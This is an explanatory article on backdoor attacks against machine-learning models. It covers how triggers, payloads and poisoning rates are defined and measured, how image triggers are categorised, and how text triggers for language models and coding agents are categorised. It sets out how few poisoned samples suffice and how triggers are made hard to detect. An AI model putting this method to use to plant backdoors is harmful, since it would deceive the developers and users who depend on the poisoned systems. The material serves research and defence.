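# How backdoor triggers are categorised, and what the categories do for comparing attacks

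## What a backdoor trigger is and how an attack is measured

A backdoor attack tampers with a machine-learning model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. The hidden rule in the model that responds to the trigger is the backdoor, and the behaviour it produces is the payload. In an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the trigger might be a small sticker and the payload a wrong class. In a language model, the trigger might be a rare word and the payload a harmful reply. Attackers have opportunities to tamper because most people who build a model download datasets, rent training from cloud companies or start from a model that a stranger has published.

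Researchers have described many of these attacks since 2017 and sort them largely by trigger, such as a visible patch, a faint overlay, a warp of the whole image, or a writing style. Nearly every paper also gives a percentage for how often its trigger works. That percentage is easiest to explain using one of the earliest and simplest attacks.

### BadNets from poisoning to test

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who has an outside company train a neural network. The user tests the finished model on held-out images and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. A dishonest company can pass this check easily, because accuracy on ordinary images does not show how the model behaves on images with a trigger.

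The original experiments used handwritten digits and traffic signs. Later papers often rerun the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Suppose an attacker wants the model to mistake other things for birds. The attacker poisons 5% of the training set by taking 2,500 images from the other nine classes, adding the same small square to the same corner of each, and changing their labels to "bird". *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) reproduces a version in which the square is a black-and-white pattern of 3 × 3 pixels, covering nine of the image's 1,024 pixels. The other 47,500 images are unchanged. The training set now has 7,500 images labelled "bird", and a third of them show trucks, cats, ships and other things with the square in the corner.

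Training then proceeds as usual, with the model adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors on the labels it has. The content of the 2,500 poisoned images doesn't help, since nothing about a truck suggests "bird". But only these images contain the square, so linking it to "bird" lets the model fit their labels while adding few errors on other images.

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched test images that the model classifies correctly. To measure the attack success rate (ASR), the tester stamps the square on test images of things other than birds and finds the share that the model calls birds. At a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports a clean accuracy of 92.35% and an ASR of 89.52% for BadNets. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark that runs many attacks and defences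 in one codebase, a model of the same architecture with no backdoor reaches a clean accuracy of 93.65%. The difference is about 130 extra mistakes per 10,000 images, though this is approximate because the figures come from different papers. A user without a clean model to compare against would have trouble noticing it.

Gu and colleagues' attacks also usually succeeded, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. On digits, they tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. The error rate on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor. The journal version of *BadNets* reports that even the weakest attack, which turned ones into fives, succeeded 99.91% of the time. On traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the model read 90.3% of stop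 signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### Trigger function, payload map and poisoning rate

Three items are enough to specify such a backdoor. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, a study of backdoors in coding agents, set them out as follows, with different letters:

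- a trigger function T, which takes an input x and returns the triggered input T(x);
- a payload map P, which takes the correct output y and returns the output the attacker wants, P(y);
- a poisoning rate ρ, the share of the training set that carries the altered pairs.

In the CIFAR-10 example, T overwrites nine pixels in a corner, P maps every class to "bird", and ρ is 0.05. An attacker can change one of these and keep the rest. In another of the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues kept the same triggers but had the payload move each digit up by one, so that a triggered 3 became a 4. The model failed to output the shifted digit on only 0.56% of triggered images. In *Kerkoporta*, the payload is a command that the coding agent's software executes. This is much worse than a wrong label, and the difference comes from P alone.

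Papers differ even in how they calculate the poisoning rate, which looks like the simplest of the three measures. Gu and colleagues kept the original images and added stamped copies. If an attacker adds 2,500 copies to 50,000 images, the poisoned share is 2,500 out of 52,500, or about 4.8%, rather than the 5% that would result from replacing 2,500 originals. That difference hardly matters, but it grows as more copies are added. Adding a stamped copy of every image produces a training set that is half poisoned, while replacing every image would poison the whole set.

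High poisoning rates are often unnecessary. Turner and colleagues found that about 75 relabelled images, 0.15% of the training set, were enough for the plain BadNets attack on CIFAR-10. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system after adding around 50 poisoned samples to roughly 600,000 clean ones, a rate below 0.01%.

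In the same notation, a dirty-label attack uses training pairs (T(x), P(y)), where the attacker changes both the image and the label. A clean-label attack uses (T(x), y), where the attacker changes the image but keeps the correct label. Clean-label attacks are designed to survive inspection, since anyone who looks at a truck labelled "bird" will see that the label is wrong. Turner and colleagues put 100 dirty-label samples among 50,000 images and ranked the images with a crude outlier filter. A person who checked the 300 most suspicious images would have found about 20 of the 100 poisoned samples.

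Backdoors are harder to plant when the stamped images are correctly labelled. If every stamped image labelled "bird" shows a bird, the model can classify it from the bird, with little need to use the square. When Turner and colleagues ran plain BadNets this way with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the target class, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes. Their own attack first alters the images slightly, so that the object is harder for a model to recognise but still clear to a human, which makes the square the easier cue. With that change, 75 correctly labelled samples raised the ASR above 50% for half the classes.

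For a trained model f, the success rate is a probability over test inputs:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = P(y) ], for inputs whose correct label is not already the target.

Turner and colleagues state the condition at the end explicitly. It matters because a stamped bird that the model calls a bird is no evidence of a backdoor. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 birds among its 10,000 test images, so a model with no backdoor would score close to 10% if they counted. Other definitions leave the condition out. In *SoK*, a review of 183 backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) divide the number of backdoor activations by the number of triggered inputs.

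Clean accuracy measures whether an attack achieves the attacker's other aim, leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged. It can miss a backdoor that occasionally activates without its trigger, which matters when the payload is a destructive command. Syros and colleagues therefore also measure a false-trigger rate, the share of clean inputs on which the payload appears.

### Why a trigger is a function and not a picture

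In BadNets, the square's position is part of the trigger, as well as its appearance. The square makes it easy to think of a trigger as a picture pasted onto other pictures, and *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a widely used survey, defines it similarly in its glossary, as a pattern. Someone could cut the square out of a poisoned image and set off the backdoor by pasting it onto a clean one, but only in the right place. Wu and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 model trained with the square in the top left corner also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner.

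With a faint overlay the picture explains less. In the attack known as Blended, which Chen and colleagues introduced, the attacker mixes a fixed pattern p into the whole image. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, write the function as

T(x) = (1 − α)x + αp,

where α is a small number. At α = 0.1 every pixel is nine parts original and one part pattern. The change to the image is α(p − x), which depends on x, so subtracting the clean image from the triggered one leaves a different remainder each time. A fixed pattern does exist here, but nobody can lift it directly off a single triggered image.

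Other triggers have no pattern at all. The WaNet attack bends the image very slightly, as uneven window glass would, moving what is already there without adding anything. The same bend changes different pixels on a cat than on a truck, and Abad, Franch and colleagues point out that for such transformations there may be no convenient distance measure under which the change is small. Style triggers, which Li and colleagues also list, re-render the input in a particular manner and leave just as little to cut out. A language model could even have a backdoor that responds to any text about events after a certain date. Two such texts might share no distinctive words, and the attacker would not need to insert anything, because people will write about those events once the date has passed.

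That last kind of case fits better with a slightly different formal description, which Gu and colleagues used in 2017. They defined the trigger as a property of inputs, with a function that returns 1 if an input has the property and 0 if it does not. Chen and colleagues used a function that turns a key into a set of inputs. In their example, the set contains photographs of different people wearing a particular pair of reading glasses, taken from different angles, and a different pair does not set off the backdoor. These descriptions are compatible, because T produces triggered inputs and the property identifies them, and both define the trigger with a function. In the BackdoorBench software, a researcher likewise adds a new data-poisoning trigger by writing a function from images to images.

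An ASR therefore applies only to the exact function the tester used, which may differ from the one used in training. Turner and colleagues trained models on a barely visible version of their corner pattern, then tested them with the fully visible one. Wherever the faint version had an ASR above 20%, the visible version raised the same model's ASR to nearly 100%, even though an ordinary description would treat the two versions as the same trigger.

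### The datasets behind the percentages

Five image collections come up again and again.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Training images | Images per class | 5% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 | about 6,000 | 3,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| CIFAR-100 | The same format with finer classes | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
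| Tiny ImageNet | Colour photographs, 64 × 64 pixels | 200 | 100,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| ImageNet-1K | Larger photographs of varying size | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 1,280 | about 64,000 |

Researchers mostly test defences on small datasets. Abad, Krček and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K.

The last two columns show why a poisoning rate means little without the name of the dataset. At a rate of 5%, an attacker relabels 2,500 images on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The target class has 5,000 real images on CIFAR-10 but only 500 on CIFAR-100, where the relabelled images outnumber them five to one. A clean-label attacker with a single target class can use only images that already belong to that class, so the poisoning rate cannot exceed 10% on CIFAR-10, 1% on CIFAR-100 or 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.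 Clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. Without any attack, the network that Wu and colleagues trained reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 70.97% on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet.

Two papers can rank the same triggers in opposite orders by ASR even when they use the same dataset, so these figures alone don't show which trigger is more effective. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* reports an ASR on CIFAR-10 of 97.27% for WaNet's warp and 89.52% for BadNets' square at the same poisoning rate. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), also on CIFAR-10, reports 84.46% for WaNet and 99.92% for BadNets, each averaged over ten attacked models.

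## The properties by which image triggers are sorted

BadNets' square and WaNet's warp differ in several of the properties used to describe triggers. The square is easy to see and covers up part of the picture in one corner, while the warp is hard to see and affects the whole picture without covering anything up. Li and colleagues gave formal conditions for visibility and several other properties, and other researchers list similar properties under different names. *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses "genericity" for whether every image gets the same trigger and "optimality" for whether the attacker tuned it. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) takes two more properties from BackdoorBench: how much of the image the trigger changes, and how the attacker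 combines it with the image.

### Blended, SIG, WaNet, SSBA and Narcissus

Besides BadNets, five attacks turn up repeatedly as examples.

Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as the faint overlay in Blended. The noise could be made stronger than the cartoon before people noticed it. With 115 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on their face-recognition system.

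SIG lays a regular wave of lighter and darker stripes over the image. It is a clean-label attack.

*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) warps every triggered image with the same smooth field of small random displacements. Models trained on these warped images alone tended to learn pixel-level traces of the processing instead of the warp, so Nguyen and Tran also trained on correctly labelled images with other random warps. On CIFAR-10, the chosen warp then had an attack success rate of 99.55%, and the model still correctly classified 93.55% of images with a different warp.

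SSBA uses a neural network to hide a short string of bits in each image, a technique borrowed from steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. The change is too faint to see and differs from image to image (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Li and colleagues describe SSBA as the first attack to achieve both properties through poisoned data alone, without any control over training.

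Narcissus is a clean-label attack designed for an attacker who knows little about the training data beyond some representative examples of the target class. Abbasi and colleagues say it is highly successful at very small poisoning rates.

### Li and colleagues' three risks

Li and colleagues start from three quantities that they call risks. In the letters used so far, with f for the trained model, T for the trigger function and P for the payload map, they are:

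- standard risk, R_s = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], the share of clean images that the model gets wrong;
- backdoor risk, R_b = Pr[ f(T(x)) ≠ P(y) ], the share of triggered images on which the payload fails to appear;
- perceivable risk, R_p = Pr[ D(T(x)) = 1 ], the share of triggered images that an inspector catches. D is a function that returns 1 if the inspector can tell that the image is malicious and 0 if not.

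Standard risk is one minus clean accuracy, and backdoor risk is one minus the ASR, provided that the tester counts the same images for both. Perceivable risk is the new element. The attacker wants all three to be low, so Li and colleagues write a poisoning attack as a single minimisation:

minimise R_s(clean images) + λ₁ · R_b(poisoned images) + λ₂ · R_p(poisoned images).

The minimisation is over the model's parameters and the trigger pattern t, which comes from a candidate set K. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ reflect how much the attacker cares about the payload and about going unnoticed.

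BadNets follows from three choices. K contains a single pattern, λ₂ is zero, and λ₁ is the number of poisoned images divided by the number of clean ones. In the CIFAR-10 example with 2,500 poisoned images, λ₁ is 2,500/47,500, or about 0.053. That looks like an odd number to pick, but it has a simple effect. R_s is an average over 47,500 images and R_b an average over 2,500, so each poisoned image would count nineteen times as much as a clean one if the two averages had equal weight. Multiplying R_b by 0.053 cancels this exactly. What remains is the total number of mistakes on the poisoned training set, divided by a constant, and reducing mistakes on the training set is what ordinary training does anyway. The attacker therefore never has to solve the minimisation. Whoever trains on the poisoned data solves it for them. (Real training uses a smooth stand-in for the count of mistakes, such as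 cross-entropy, because a raw count gives no hint of which way to adjust the parameters.)

Blended uses the same three choices as BadNets and differs only in T, which mixes the trigger into the image instead of overwriting pixels. Chen and colleagues designed Blended to be hard to notice, but λ₂ is zero and nothing in the objective rewards faintness. The attacker instead makes the trigger faint by choosing a small opacity α beforehand.

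Other attacks include stealth in the objective. If λ₂ is infinite and D returns 1 whenever the triggered image differs from the original by more than ε, the attacker must find the best trigger that changes the image by at most ε. Li and colleagues print this inequality reversed, which would forbid small changes and permit large ones, but their definition of D makes the intended direction clear.

### Visible or invisible

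A trigger is visible if a person can see it in the triggered image T(x), written D(T(x)) = 1, and invisible if not, written D(T(x)) = 0. The usual examples are BadNets' square for visible triggers and WaNet's warp for invisible ones. Nguyen and Tran judged the warp almost impossible to see as long as they kept its strength and the number of independent bends below certain values.

The condition is ambiguous because D depends on the inspector, which Li and colleagues allow to be a person or a machine, and the two can disagree. Abbasi and colleagues cite research showing that many triggers leave unusual high-frequency traces, meaning fine pixel-to-pixel variation that a program can measure but a person overlooks. Taken literally, the definition would count such a trigger as visible. In practice, researchers nearly always mean visible to people, and even then they tend to classify triggers by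 how they were designed to look rather than by testing whether people notice them. Li and colleagues, for example, count Blended as invisible, though people in Nguyen and Tran's study usually picked out its images.

Chen and colleagues also ran an attack whose trigger could be classed as either visible or invisible. They blended a pair of purple sunglasses into training photographs at an opacity of 0.2, which made the glasses hard to make out, and then tested the model with the glasses at full opacity. With 57 poisoned samples, the ASR was above 90%. Someone checking the training set would probably miss this trigger, but someone watching the camera feed would almost certainly see it, so anyone who calls a trigger "visible" needs to say which images the inspector sees.

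### Local or global

Dunnett and colleagues use "coverage" for how much of the image a trigger alters. A local trigger changes a small portion, as in BadNets, whose nine pixels make up 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. A global trigger changes a significant portion, and Blended changes essentially all of the pixels. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) keeps the distinction, sorting its test attacks into local and global with these same two examples.

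The definitions of local and global triggers set no threshold between the two, but most attacks clearly fit one or the other. An exception is Nguyen and Tran's 2020 input-aware attack, which generates a small coloured pattern for each image, varying its position and size. Dunnett and colleagues list the attack as local but note that the pattern can affect the image globally. Large glasses on a closely cropped face are hard to classify for the same reason.

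A local trigger can also be hard to see. An attacker can blend a small square into a corner as faintly as a full-size cartoon, and Turner and colleagues used a barely visible corner pattern.

### Additive or non-additive

Dunnett and colleagues call a trigger additive if the attacker adds a pattern to the image, T(x) = x + p. The other common mode they give is "replacement", where the pattern replaces some of the pixels. SIG's stripes are additive. WaNet is neither, because it has no pattern and instead moves the existing pixels according to a rule.

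Any change to an image fits the formula, because p can be defined as the difference between T(x) and x. "Additive" is therefore informative only if p is the same for every image. That condition excludes Blended, whose change to each pixel depends on the original image, but Dunnett and colleagues list Blended as additive.

Under a looser definition, which handles this better, a trigger is additive if each pixel of T(x) is a weighted sum of the original pixel and the corresponding pixel of a fixed pattern. Chen and colleagues' formula for the blended glasses fits this definition, since it gives (1 − α)x + αp inside the outline of the glasses and leaves x unchanged outside it. If the outline covers the whole image, the formula becomes Blended. If α is 1, the glasses completely replace what is behind them, as BadNets' square does, so BadNets also counts as additive. BadNets is the borderline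 case, because Wu and colleagues classify it as additive and Dunnett and colleagues do not. WaNet is non-additive under either definition.

### Sample-agnostic or sample-specific

Li and colleagues call an attack sample-agnostic if all triggered images contain the same trigger pattern t, and sample-specific if the pattern differs between images. BadNets is sample-agnostic, while SSBA, the input-aware attack and LIRA are sample-specific. The input-aware attack's patterns are also designed not to be reusable, so one generated for a picture of a cat does not set off the backdoor on a picture of a truck. LIRA trains a network to produce separate invisible noise for each input, as *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes. The distinction matters to defenders because many defences look for one pattern that works on every image. Not all sample-specific triggers are faint. SSBA's are, as *Detecting Backdoors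 During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) points out, but the input-aware attack's are easy to see.

WaNet is hard to classify as sample-agnostic or sample-specific. Nguyen and Tran's attacker selects one displacement field and uses it on every image in training and at test time, which suggests that WaNet is sample-agnostic. But the field changes different pixels by different amounts on each image, and both Wu and colleagues and Dunnett and colleagues classify WaNet as sample-specific. Judging by pixel changes would make almost every trigger sample-specific, since even BadNets' square changes a dark corner more than a bright one. Checking whether T is the same for every image doesn't help either, because SSBA also has a single T, which includes the trained network. A more workable test is whether the attacker computes anything afresh from the individual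 image to decide what the trigger will be. SSBA's network does this and WaNet's field does not, so WaNet is sample-agnostic by this test.

ReFool disguises its trigger as a reflection in glass. It doesn't fit well as either a fixed trigger or one computed from each image, because its pattern varies between images but comes from a stock of reflections. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* describes it as using several different triggers that all lead to the same target.

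Many papers use "static" and "dynamic" for this distinction. Abad and colleagues treat static and sample-agnostic as synonyms, while Wu and colleagues record them in separate columns. "Static" also has an older, different meaning. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) call a trigger static if it has the same appearance and location in the training and test images, and they show that such attacks are vulnerable when the test trigger doesn't match the training trigger. A BadNets square moved a few pixels to the left at test time is still sample-agnostic but no longer static in their sense.

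### Fixed in advance or optimised

Formally, a trigger is non-optimised if the set of candidates K has exactly one member and optimised if it has more than one. The BadNets trigger is non-optimised because the attacker just chooses a square. Li and colleagues trace optimised triggers to a method that adjusts the pattern to maximise the response of selected neurons in the model. Later researchers looked for patterns that push most images towards the target class.

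For optimised triggers, the single minimisation becomes two nested ones. The inner one finds the pattern t with the lowest backdoor risk for a given model, and the outer one finds the model parameters given that pattern. Some attackers alternate between the two. But a pattern tuned on one model may overfit to it, and Li and colleagues report that such triggers often generalise poorly to models with a different structure.

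K has to mean the candidate triggers that the minimisation searches. If it meant every trigger the attacker might have picked, no trigger would be non-optimised. WaNet's attacker, for example, generates a displacement field at random and uses the first one without comparing it with others. Many other fields were possible, but K has only one member. The same is true of Chen and colleagues' random-noise pattern and of their sunglasses, an arbitrary picture from the internet.

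### Semantic or non-semantic

A trigger is semantic if t is a meaningful part of the scene that an ordinary photograph might contain. The square in BadNets is non-semantic. As an example of a semantic trigger, Li and colleagues cite an attack that assigns a chosen label to all training images of green cars, or of cars with racing stripes. A model with this backdoor misclassifies even an unedited photograph of a green car. A semantic trigger can also be a combination of objects. In one of the survey's illustrations, a picture that contains both a bird and a person is classified as a car, but neither is enough alone.

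When the trigger is a green car, the attacker may not have to insert anything, as with the language-model trigger that depends on a date. Gu and colleagues' definition of a trigger as a property of inputs therefore fits this case better than a function T does.

Glasses are the standard example of an accessory that works as a semantic trigger, but they are also a borderline case between semantic and patch triggers. Glasses worn in front of a camera are a natural part of the scene. In Chen and colleagues' digital experiments, however, the glasses were an image laid over other people's faces, which makes them much like BadNets' square with a more elaborate outline. Abbasi and colleagues list eyeglass frames as both patch and semantic triggers.

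In Chen and colleagues' other attack, the trigger is one complete photograph, such as one of the attacker's face, and the backdoor is meant to respond to that photograph and slightly noisy versions of it. Five poisoned samples among roughly 600,000 were enough to implant it. The trigger is meaningful, but it is the whole input rather than part of a scene.

### Digital or physical

An attack is digital if the attacker makes the triggered image entirely by editing, and physical if some step takes place in the real world. Chang and colleagues call this property "space", which means something else in the next definition. The Blended attack is digital, and Chen and colleagues thought it impractical for many real attacks because someone standing in front of a camera cannot lay a faint cartoon over the entire picture. Gu and colleagues carried out a physical attack by sticking a Post-it note on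 a stop sign.

The same backdoor can have triggers of both types. Gu and colleagues planted theirs with edited images and set it off with a paper note, so the property describes how a trigger is used as much as the trigger itself. Mismatch between training and test is a problem here too, because a sticker's size and position in the image change with the camera's distance and angle. Li and colleagues report that attacks built on edited images often fail for this reason. Training on rotated and shrunken versions of the trigger can make these attacks more robust.

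Nguyen and Tran tested an intermediate case by showing warped images on a screen, photographing the screen, and giving the photographs to the model. The ASR stayed near 100%. This attack counts as physical under Li and colleagues' condition, which requires only that physical space be involved in generating the image. But the warp was applied digitally, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could bend a real car or street sign in the required way.

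### UNICORN's general formula

These properties describe triggers without saying how to write one down, and the formulas so far have little in common. BadNets replaces pixels, Blended averages them and WaNet moves them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, needed one formula for all of them because they wanted to work backwards, reconstructing an unknown trigger from a suspicious model. Earlier tools for this purpose mostly searched for a small fixed pattern of pixels, which works for a patch but not for a warp. Their definition has three steps. The attacker transforms the image into another representation, replaces part of it there, and transforms the result back:

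T(x) = φ⁻¹( (1 − m) ⊙ φ(x) + m ⊙ t ).

The function φ maps the image to the new representation, and φ⁻¹ maps it back. Wang and colleagues require that applying φ and then φ⁻¹, with no replacement in between, return the original image. The mask m sets where and how strongly to replace, t is the replacement content, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication.

For a patch, φ does nothing, so the new representation is just the image's pixels. The mask is 1 on the nine corner pixels and 0 elsewhere. If a corner pixel has a brightness of 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, and the pattern is white there, the formula gives (1 − 1) × 120 + 1 × 255 = 255, so the pixel turns white. A pixel of the same brightness outside the corner stays at (1 − 0) × 120 + 0 × 255 = 120. Blended changes only the mask, which has the value α everywhere. At α = 0.1, the same corner pixel becomes 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 255 = 133.5, slightly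 brighter than before. The blended sunglasses have a mask of 0.2 on the glasses and 0 on the rest of the face.

A warp needs a φ other than the identity. One that satisfies the round-trip condition represents the image as a picture paired with a grid, which gives the offset from each position to the point where its colour is found. For an ordinary image every entry in the grid is zero, because each position takes its own colour. The mask is 0 on the picture and 1 on the grid, and t is WaNet's displacement field, so the replacement leaves the picture unchanged and puts the displacements in the grid. Then φ⁻¹ redraws the image using those offsets. If the offset for some position is half a pixel to the right, and the two nearest pixels have brightnesses of 100 and 140, the new value is their average, 120. In a patch of clear sky both pixels would have the same brightness, so the value would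 not change. The grid is therefore the fixed part of the trigger, while the resulting pixel changes depend on the picture.

Wang and colleagues group existing attacks by the representation, or "space", in which the replacement takes place.

| Space | What the attacker alters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Colour values directly | BadNets' patch, Blended, SIG |
| Signal | The image as a signal, through a processing filter | The Instagram filters 1977 and Kelvin, and the Moon filter |
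| Feature | More abstract features, such as the image's geometry | WaNet |
| Numerical | The numbers that encode the colours | BppAttack, which reduces their precision |

The numerical space is the least intuitive, so a simple form of rounding that fits the formula is a useful example. A computer stores a brightness of 119 as the eight binary digits 01110111. If φ separates the last three digits from the others and the attacker replaces those three with zeros, the result is 01110000, or 112. Doing this to every pixel makes the picture's shading slightly coarser, and that coarseness is the trigger.

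The formula is weak as a definition because, with enough freedom in φ, it fits any change to an image. For example, φ could attach a switch to each image, the mask could flip the switch, and φ⁻¹ could apply any function when the switch is on. Wang and colleagues recognise that an unrestricted search would find transformations unrelated to the backdoor, so their tool, which trains two neural networks to act as φ and φ⁻¹, adds restrictions. The mask must be small, the triggered image must resemble the original, and the trigger must produce a response inside the model that determines the output whatever else the image shows. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the reconstructed triggers had an average ASR of 95.60%. It is mostly the restrictions, not the formula, that separate triggers from other transformations. The formula mainly provides a common notation and shows that a trigger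 can be a fixed replacement in one representation and look different on every image in another.

### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

All the properties so far concern the image or how the attacker made the trigger, but the one proposed in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) depends on a model. It is the trigger's effect on the predictions of a classifier that was trained on clean data and has no backdoor. A positive trigger moves the prediction closer to the attacker's target class, a negative trigger moves it further away, and a neutral trigger has no effect.

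Most triggers are neutral. A chequered square in the corner of a dog photograph does not make a clean model more likely to classify it as a cat, so the model has to learn the link between square and cat entirely from the poisoned samples. To make a positive trigger, Huang and colleagues borrow a method from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered just enough to fool an ordinary model. They train their own clean classifier and change the image in small steps, each in the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, while keeping the total change below a limit. Stepping in the direction that lowers a class's score gives a negative trigger, and they found those a poor choice for planting a backdoor. This makes sense, since training would first have to overcome the trigger's own effect.

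A trigger can be tuned without being positive, although every positive trigger is tuned to something. The Marksman attack, for example, trains a network to generate faint triggers for any target class, and optimises those triggers together with the model that will contain the backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that these triggers did not fool a clean classifier, so they count them as neutral.

The definition applies to a particular combination of image, target and classifier. A perturbation that moves a cat towards "dog" may do nothing for "truck", and another clean model might respond to it less. The label "positive" therefore carries over to other cases less well than "local" or "visible", which anyone can check by looking at the image. The label is still useful because if a trigger already fools some clean models, part of its success rate is not due to the backdoor, and the ASR alone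 doesn't show this. Huang and colleagues report that their positive triggers had a low success rate without poisoning and a much higher one with it. A tester can separate the trigger's own effect from the backdoor's by running the same triggered images through a model trained on clean data.

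## Triggers in text, code and AI agents

Researchers describe text triggers with much of the vocabulary they developed for image triggers, and parts of it fit well. An inserted word is local, like BadNets' square, because it leaves the rest of the text unchanged. A writing style is global, like Blended's overlay, because it affects every sentence. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), an account of a US government research programme on backdoored models, likens style triggers to an Instagram filter that changes the colour of a whole photograph, although the programme did not test any such triggers. Text triggers can also be optimised. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) adapts an idea from image attacks to search for the words that work best on a given task.

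Style triggers, like WaNet's warp, are hard to classify as sample-agnostic or sample-specific because the attacker applies the same transformation to every sample, but it changes each one differently. A Biblical style, for example, changes different words in each text.

The "additive" category does not apply to text. Blended can mix a pattern into an image at 10% strength, but an attacker can't insert a word at partial strength. The distinction between digital and physical triggers is also much less useful for text, since typed characters don't change with distance or lighting. It matters more whether someone has to type the trigger or it can arise in ordinary use.

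### Seven categories of text trigger

Most text triggers in the literature fit one of seven categories.

| Category | What activates the backdoor | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted word or string | A particular word or group of characters | "screenplay" in a film review |
| Inserted sentence | A particular sentence or phrase | "I watched this movie" |
| Sentence structure | A grammatical pattern, in any words | "When the rain stopped, the children went outside" |
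| Writing style or emotion | A manner of writing | A request in the language of a legal contract |
| Topic or meaning | What the text is about, in any wording | "A dog runs after a ball in the park" or "In the park, a hound chases a ball" |
| Several parts together | A combination, when no part is enough alone | "instantly" in an instruction and "frankly" in the text it applies to |
| Context condition | A fact about the situation | The user is in Reykjavik |

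The "screenplay" example comes from *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (Omar, 2023), a survey that describes an attack by Azizi and colleagues on a model for judging film reviews. The model rated a review that called a film "devoid of merit" as negative with 91% confidence, but rated it as positive with 95% confidence when the phrase became "devoid of screenplay merit". Other attackers use meaningless strings, such as "cf", the example in *A Survey of Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024). Papers on text often call this kind of attack BadNets too. In the version that *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison, the word can appear anywhere in the instruction, unlike the square in the original BadNets attack.

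*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives "I watched this movie" as an example of an inserted sentence. An attacker can choose a sentence that suits the subject so that it doesn't look out of place.

*Hidden Killer* (Qi and colleagues, 2021) introduced sentence structure as a trigger. Later papers repeatedly use one structure, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and a main clause, as in the example about the rain. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) selects it as the rarest of the twenty most common English structures. Liu and colleagues also use it, as does *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026). Much of the evidence about this category therefore concerns a single structure, and another might be harder for a model to learn.

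*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) tests six writing styles as triggers, including Biblical, Shakespearean, legal and informal. Liu and colleagues used emotion instead, rewriting requests to sound hostile, cold, enthusiastic or humble while keeping the task the same. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or 364 requests in their main dataset, the ASR was above 98.25% on their main models.

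Such a model may be responding to the emotion or to words that tend to accompany it, and the two are hard to tell apart. One of Liu and colleagues' hostile requests is partly in capitals and repeats a swear word, and either could easily serve as a cue. To check for this, they tested surface features separately and rewrote emotional requests to remove the emotion. No word-level cue they examined fully explained the behaviour, although a combination of cues might.

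Some style triggers have no name. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) notes that paraphrasing by a particular language model can act as a trigger, presumably because each model has habits that another model can learn to recognise. Zhao and colleagues call one such attack, which uses ChatGPT to rewrite the samples, "triggerless". But if a trigger is defined as a property of inputs, the attack does have one, which is that ChatGPT wrote the text.

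A trigger based on topic or meaning should still work when the text is completely reworded. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) defines the meaning by four elements (subject, action, object and scene) and varies the words around them. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts such semantic triggers with "syntactic" ones. It uses "syntactic" for triggers made of particular words, whereas *Hidden Killer* uses it for sentence structure.

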